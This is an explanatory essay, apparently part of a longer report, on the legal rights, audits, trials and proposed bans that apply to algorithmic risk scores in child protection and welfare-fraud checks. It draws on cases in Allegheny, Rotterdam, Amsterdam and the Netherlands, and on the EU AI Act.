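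Families would often have no right under European law to have a child protection score explained. Allegheny's staff have screened out many referrals in the top score band, so a European court would probably find that people, not the score, were deciding. The agency could defeat a family's claim to an explanation by showing that staff often overrule the tool. The family would have a stronger case if the score set a default that supervisors had to justify rejecting.

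If the rule does apply, people can demand a useful explanation. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of CK, an Austrian whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain in plain terms how it had used CK's data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. For a parent, such an explanation might be that the score would have been 14 without the jail booking. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides what the person may see.

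The GDPR also lets people ask for a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected, whether or not a decision was automated, so these rights cover advisory scores and AI-written notes. Governments may limit them, for instance to protect a child or an investigation. The rights work better for facts than for predictions, because a father can prove that a booking is not his but not that his child's chance of removal was 8 percent rather than 20.

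The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. If an authority bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act classes as high-risk, and the decision significantly harms someone's health, safety or basic rights, that person can ask what part the system played. Authorities must also tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them, which would give parents the notice they now lack.

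The EU AI Act's right to an explanation depends on a list of high-risk uses, so advisory systems can fall outside it. The list includes systems that authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim them, so it should cover many tools for checking benefit claims. It does not mention child protection screening, and an agency could argue that an investigation is neither a benefit nor a service. Simple arithmetic like Robodebt's would probably not count as AI. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for the listed systems to 2 December 2027. The right is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the postponed classification, so it is unlikely to be of much use before then.

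### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions after leaving the EU and then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person affected, let that person respond to and challenge the decision, and provide human review on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

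These safeguards would be valuable to someone facing an automated debt, but they do not apply if a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. A screening team that discusses a referral for several minutes would clearly meet that test. An official who approves 200 flagged claims in a morning might not, but a claimant would have to know about the 200 approvals to argue this. An AI-written note is not a decision, so a parent who wants to change one has to rely on the ordinary rights to see personal data and have it corrected.

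### The child nobody appeals for

All these rights belong to the person the state acts against. A child the agency wrongly leaves at home has no decision to appeal and may be too young to ask for a review. If the score was too low, the parents have no reason to complain, and a neighbour who reported the family may never hear what the agency did.

Better appeals would mostly correct scores that are too high. Suppose an agency has 100 seriously wrong scores, 50 too high and 50 too low, and families get 30 of the high ones corrected. The agency now has 70 wrong scores, 50 of which understate a child's danger. No child is worse off, because the low scores were already wrong. But an agency that judged its tool by successful appeals would hear only about families it had treated too harshly, and might respond by flagging fewer children.

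American law offers these children little even after they have been harmed. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a father in Wisconsin had beaten his four-year-old son Joshua so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. A caseworker had recorded suspicious injuries for months but left him at home. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the county had not violated Joshua's right to due process, because the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. European law requires more of the state. In *Z and Others v. United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated the rights of four siblings whom a council had knowingly left in severe neglect for more than four years. But that judgment came nearly a decade after the children went into care.

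An agency has to look for these errors itself. Experienced staff could re-examine a random sample of the referrals it screened out, including ones with low scores, and check hospital records for the children whose cases it did not pursue. The agency could also let a teacher or doctor who made a referral ask for a second look. That would help some children, but if the agency let everyone who calls do the same, an angry ex-partner would have another way to keep a case open.

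### What affected parents ask for

There is little research with the families concerned. In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with people who had been through the child welfare system and people who worked in it. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the agencies that would use them. The researchers, who included the Allegheny tool's two lead developers, thought more openness and better communication could make people more comfortable.

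*Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) drew on seven workshops with 35 people who had experience of the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that predictive models would continue or worsen existing problems. They proposed using data to support families instead, and suggested changes that needed little or no technology. The parents' main objection was to being scored, so showing them their scores would not have met it.

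Workshops like these attract people with strong views and cannot show what most investigated parents think. Neither study tested whether parents who saw a score could find mistakes in it.

Charity Chandler-Cole, a mother of four who sits on Los Angeles County's Commission for Children and Families, told the Associated Press that she worried about what the county's model took into account. As a teenager she went into foster care after an arrest for shoplifting underwear for her younger sister. Years later, social workers came to her door because someone had claimed that a grand piano was thrown at her nephew, though she did not own a piano. The agency soon cleared her, and a court had expunged the teenage offence, but nobody had given her a way to check whether the model took account of either fact. The developers say they left criminal history out of the Los Angeles tool, so the shoplifting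 may never have counted against her.

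## Should agencies stop using these tools or use them under conditions?

In 2026, the US government funded ten child welfare agencies to develop predictive models, while a Dutch state commission urged its government to stop profiling citizens. They mostly had different tools in mind. The case for a ban is strongest for fraud scores, because a benefits office can pick claims to check at random instead. A child abuse hotline can't pick referrals at random, and some trial evidence supports using risk scores there. For those scores, it makes more sense to ask what an agency should have to prove, and tell families, before it uses one.

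### The federal case for expansion

*Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, a US Administration for Children and Families issue brief dated 5 March 2026, compares predictive models with the manual checklists that most American agencies use. It describes the checklists as slow to complete, prone to human error and influence, and minimally accurate. It describes predictive models, which use information already in the agency's case system, as more accurate, more consistent and far less work.

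These tools should be compared with what staff would otherwise use, as Dare and Gambrill argued about Allegheny's tool. Here, that means a checklist or whatever a screener happens to notice in the file.

But "accurate" here means good at predicting an official event, such as a child's removal from home. Even a correct warning helps little if staff don't act on it, as happened in the Los Angeles case that Michael Nash reviewed.

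The brief is fairly cautious about results, saying that trials and other studies indicate that the tools have "the potential" to improve child safety, save time and reduce disparities. It says uses "include or could include" staffing decisions, recruiting foster carers and matching children with them, so parts of its list are proposals. The evidence of fewer injuries comes from a trial of hotline screening in one Colorado county, which can't show that a model is good at choosing a foster home.

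### What the federal grants require

In August, the government announced $6 million for agencies in Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026). The call for applications, the Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offers each agency between $400,000 and $600,000 for three years. Projects may score hotline referrals, flag high-risk investigations, balance caseloads or recruit foster homes, so some may not score families at all.

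Every agency must monitor its model continuously and explain how it will recalibrate the model by re-examining the weights, set risk thresholds, and check that the thresholds suit the area. The requirement is worthwhile because agencies have often used checklists with the same weights everywhere and no local validation. But it might not catch a fault like Allegheny's, where the weights were fine but the software gave the model wrong data for 16 months.

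The agency's plan must also include "opportunities for clinical overrides", which let staff set a score aside using their professional judgment. The notice does not require agencies to measure whether staff override wrong scores more often than right ones. It also does not protect staff who disagree with the model, although some Allegheny screeners accepted scores they doubted because managers were watching the override rate.

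Under the notice, agencies should engage families and other local people in design and oversight, "with a focus on transparency and community engagement". Applicants earn marks for this but decide what it involves. An agency could presumably satisfy the notice with an advisory panel that meets a few times a year.

The notice does not require agencies to tell families that they have a score, give reasons for it, show parents the records behind it, or offer an appeal. Agencies may still do all this, and the government could have asked two or three of the ten agencies to test whether families can find mistakes in those records.

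The marking scheme also gives little weight to evaluation. An evaluation plan is worth 10 of the 120 available marks, the same as the bonus for joining, or intending to join, a federal campaign called A Home for Every Child. The notice does not require a comparison group or an outside evaluator. But applicants must explain how they will keep key parts of the project going after the grant ends, so they must plan to continue them before anyone knows whether the model works.

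Another rule could discourage agencies from checking for racial bias. The notice bars spending on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research, but it also calls for experience in "bias mitigation". An agency that wants to compare its model's error rates for Black and White children might be unsure whether the grant can pay for the analysis. Yet the government's own brief lists smaller disparities among the benefits of these models, and nobody can confirm that benefit without measuring the disparities.

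### What each proposed ban would end

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines risk profiling as estimating how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. It calls for a ban on the practice in law enforcement, migration and social security, even when an official makes the final decision. The ban would cover simple rule-based scoring as well as machine learning.

Child protection is not on that list. A model that predicts a finding of abuse, like New York City's, seems to fit the definition of risk profiling, while one that predicts removal fits it less clearly. For profiling outside the three banned areas, Amnesty International proposes safeguards, including an independent human rights assessment, public registration, telling people that a system is processing their data, and a real way to challenge the result. Agencies that can't show their system is compatible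 with human rights standards would have to stop or pause it. Allegheny County would have trouble meeting these conditions because it doesn't tell parents their scores.

*Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, goes further and urges the Dutch state to end all current and planned data-driven profiling. The government set up the commission after the childcare benefits scandal. Most of the report's argument concerns fraud and enforcement, but its definition of profiling covers any government body that sorts citizens by shared characteristics drawn from data.

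| Use | Amnesty International | Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme |
|---|---|---|
| Score that picks benefit claims for a fraud check | Ban | Stop |
| Risk score at a child abuse hotline | Outside the named ban; safeguards for other profiling | Stop, on the commission's broad definition |
| Score that picks families for voluntary help | Outside the named ban; safeguards for other profiling | Advises against it for now |
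| Check for a mismatch in one person's own income records | Allowed, if the state has to prove any abuse or fraud | Compatible with its proposal to check everyone |

As the last row shows, both positions allow computers to check claims. Under either one, Robodebt could have compared tax and benefit records, but it could not have made people disprove the debts that the comparison suggested.

Some advocates and parents, including many participants in the child welfare workshops run by Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, object to scoring families in any form. Their position would rule out the hotline scores and probably the scores used to offer help. Applied consistently, it would also rule out the point-scoring checklists that agencies used long before predictive models. If agencies banned only the newer models, many families would still be scored with the older tools.

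The Dutch advice is not binding. The commission repeated it in its final report in June, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). In the lower house, Beckerman proposed that the government carry out the advice (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The interior minister told parliament in July that the cabinet would respond to both reports together, but gave no date (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026).

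### Random checks instead of fraud scores

Amnesty International bases its case on 133 academic publications and its own earlier investigations. It mainly objects that a fraud score treats people as suspects because they resemble others, even when nothing they have done suggests fraud. More data can't fix this, because agencies use mistakes as a proxy for fraud and find more of them in the groups they check most.

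It also argues that human review comes too late to prevent discrimination, because the unequal treatment starts when the system selects someone. The Dutch childcare case, where officials had no control over which families the model sent them, supports this.

The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme also argues that agencies can miss the total burden their checks place on a person. Suppose a tax office, a city and a student grants agency each run a profile, and each decides that its own checks are proportionate. All three may select the same people, and none would notice because each looks only at its own system. The commission therefore wants a central supervisor to test profiles before use if the government insists on keeping them.

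Both would prefer that agencies choose claims at random, and the commission also suggests checking everyone. Suppose a benefits office can check 1,200 claims a year by hand, about as many as the Dutch model sent to officials. If 5 percent of claims contain a serious error, random checks will find 60. If a score doubles the hit rate to 10 percent, the office will find 120. Without the score, the office would therefore find 60 fewer errors a year. Checking all 583,000 households by hand would take nearly 500 times as many checks, so checking everyone is realistic only for quick comparisons a computer can do.

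Random selection would also put 1,140 honest claimants through a check instead of 1,080. But it would spread the checks evenly and let the office learn how common errors are, which it can't do by looking only at high-scoring claims. The commission also points out that people who know the profile rarely picks their group may become less careful, so using a score could uncover more errors while making compliance worse overall.

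Amnesty International goes too far when it says that these models can't predict individual behaviour accurately, because a score can be wrong about most people and still beat a random draw. It is more convincing when it says that a higher detection rate doesn't prove that fraud has fallen. Finding an error early can also spare a claimant a large debt later, which was the original aim of the Dutch model, and a ban would give up some of that benefit. For a benefits office, though, the loss is mostly money, and it can recover much of that by simplifying its forms and helping people fill them in, as Amnesty also recommends.

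### Why a hotline is different

Amnesty International wants fraud investigators to have a specific allegation about a particular person, which a child protection hotline already has. The score adds a summary of the family's history. Without the score, the screener could still open the file and consider that history.

Stopping a child protection score also carries different risks from stopping a fraud score. If the Colorado estimate is right, more children would be hospitalized with injuries in a similar county that switched off its score. If the estimate is wrong or doesn't apply elsewhere, the county would lose little by stopping and would spare some parents investigations prompted by misleading scores. One trial can't settle this for every agency, but it does mean that a blanket halt could harm children, and nobody has shown that halting fraud scores would do the same.

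Unlike a county that has run a trial, a county with no local evidence can hold off on using a score without giving up any proven benefit. This is a good argument for making a trial a condition of using a score, and it applies equally to agencies that already use one.

### Trials and audits

Small tests showed the weaknesses of the Japanese and English models, but Illinois learned that its scores made no sense only after caseworkers had started receiving them.

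Tests on old records are only a start, since they can't show how staff will react to a score. The next step is to introduce scores for randomly chosen teams or families and measure an outcome that the agency doesn't decide, such as injuries. The agency should also say in advance what result would make it stop. Otherwise it will be tempted to keep a disappointing model that it has already paid for.

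Independent auditors can answer other questions, but how much they can find depends on what they receive. Rotterdam, for example, used a welfare fraud model to rank about 30,000 benefit recipients for investigation. It stopped in 2021, after the city's own court of audit had criticised the model. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Wired later obtained the model and its training data, which came from 12,707 past investigations.

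Because the journalists had the model on their own computers, they could invent a claimant, change one detail and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it. Some of the model's 315 inputs were caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance. A list of the inputs would have shown that the city used these impressions, but not how much they affected the score or how several disadvantages added up for a single mother who had recently arrived in the country.

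Access to the model didn't reveal how officials treated the people they investigated, or how many errors they would have found by choosing people at random. The journalists published in 2023, after the city had stopped using the model, so their work protected nobody from that version. The American auditors of Allegheny's tool also published after the county had moved to a new version. For an audit to make a difference, the agency has to hand over the model before launch and after every major update, and someone has to have the power to make the agency act on the findings.

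### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build such a tool responsibly. From 2021 it developed Smart Check to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look before the city paid. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the real problems. They left gender and nationality out of the model, consulted experts and tested it for bias.

An early version of the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data to reduce the difference, and in tests this appeared to work. Amsterdam tried the revised model on real applications from April to July 2023. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model used 15 data points to label an application "research-worthy" or not, and an employee then checked the result.

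MIT Technology Review (2025), Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data from the pilot, and reported that the model was neither fair nor effective. It now wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city scrapped it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, the reason was the remaining bias.

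The bias probably came back because the developers had corrected it in old data. Reweighting makes a model fairer on the people in its training records, but new applicants may differ from those people. It can also shift errors onto a group that nobody was checking, since correcting a gap between nationalities does not correct one between genders. The developers could have tried again, but each correction would have needed another pilot on real people.

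Opponents of profiling can fairly cite Smart Check, because a wealthy city with good intentions and plenty of time could not make a fraud model fair. Supporters of conditional use can fairly cite it too, because the pilot revealed the problem within months and the city stopped. But these supporters have to accept that if conditions are to mean anything, some projects will fail to meet them after years of work, and the agency has to be willing to cancel those projects. That willingness is hard to write into a rule, and the American grant notice, with its plans for keeping projects going, encourages agencies to continue.

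After the city dropped Smart Check, caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to check. This did not make the checks fair, and the caseworkers' choices need the same tests for bias that Smart Check failed.

### What a public register can do

During the pilot, residents could read in Smart Check's register entry that the model existed, what it did and that a person checked its output. New York City's yearly list of tools gives similar information for child protection. Journalists and lawyers can use such entries to ask for more information about tools that nobody outside the agency would otherwise know about.

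Algorithm registers depend on agencies describing their own systems honestly. In the Netherlands, registration is often voluntary and agencies classify their own systems. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme cites a 2025 study by the non-profit Algorithm Audit in which government bodies had rated only 13 of 370 algorithms as high-risk, which the researchers disputed. Early in 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned that agencies were misclassifying algorithms to avoid transparency rules. Requiring agencies by law to register their algorithms, and having an outside body decide the risk class, would solve much of this problem.

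A parent could learn from a complete register that a county scores referrals, but not that it scored their family and counted someone else's jail booking. The agency would have to write to the family to tell them that.

### Scores that decide who gets offered help

Many people who object to using risk scores in investigations are more comfortable with using them to offer help. Allegheny County has done this since 2020 with Hello Baby, a voluntary programme for parents of newborns. Every family can use its basic services, such as advice by text message. To find families for more intensive support, the county uses a predictive risk model that estimates from existing records how likely a court is to remove the baby by the age of three. Parents can opt out of the scoring, and the county has promised not to use the scores in child protection investigations.

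A wrong score does less damage when it leads only to an offer of voluntary help. Suppose, for illustration, that a county has 10,000 births a year and 100 of the babies will later enter foster care. A model picks the 500 babies at highest risk and includes 40 of those 100. It is wrong about the other 460, but their parents are offered a home visitor and can say no. The more serious mistake is missing 60 babies who will enter foster care, and a county can reduce that harm by letting any parent ask for the same support.

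The offer can harm families if accepting it leads to their being reported to the agency. Home visitors in Pennsylvania have to report suspected abuse, as teachers and doctors do. If they report 5 percent of the 500 families, that makes 25 referrals. Some of those may protect a baby, but others may come from a visitor who sees an untidy flat that nobody would have entered without the score. Parents who know this may turn down help they need, and those with most reason to fear the agency are likely to be those the model ranks highest.

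Hello Baby also scores families whom nobody has reported. Dare and Gambrill thought a referral gave the county grounds to look into a family's records, and these families have no referral. Opting out is a weak form of consent for a parent who has just had a baby and may not read the leaflet. Asking parents to opt in would be more respectful, but the county would probably miss many of the families it most wants to reach.

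The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme accepts that supportive profiling could work in theory but advises against it for now. It doubts that agencies can keep track of what later happens to the data, and it fears that the people who depend most on the state will be scrutinised repeatedly. In its view, governments have more direct ways to help. A county could, for instance, offer a home visit to every new parent in its poorest neighbourhoods without scoring anybody. This would cost more per high-risk family reached, but parents would not have to wonder whether a risk score had prompted the visit.

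Such a programme is hard to evaluate. Later referrals are a poor measure because home visitors may report problems that would otherwise go unseen, so referrals could rise even if children are safer. Comparing families who accept help with those who refuse is also unreliable, since the two groups probably differed from the start. A county could instead compare all the families just above the cut-off for intensive support with all those just below it, whether or not they accepted help, and look at injuries treated in hospital as well as removals. It should also count how many investigations began with a report from the programme's staff, and publish that number so parents can see it before they decide whether to let a home visitor in.
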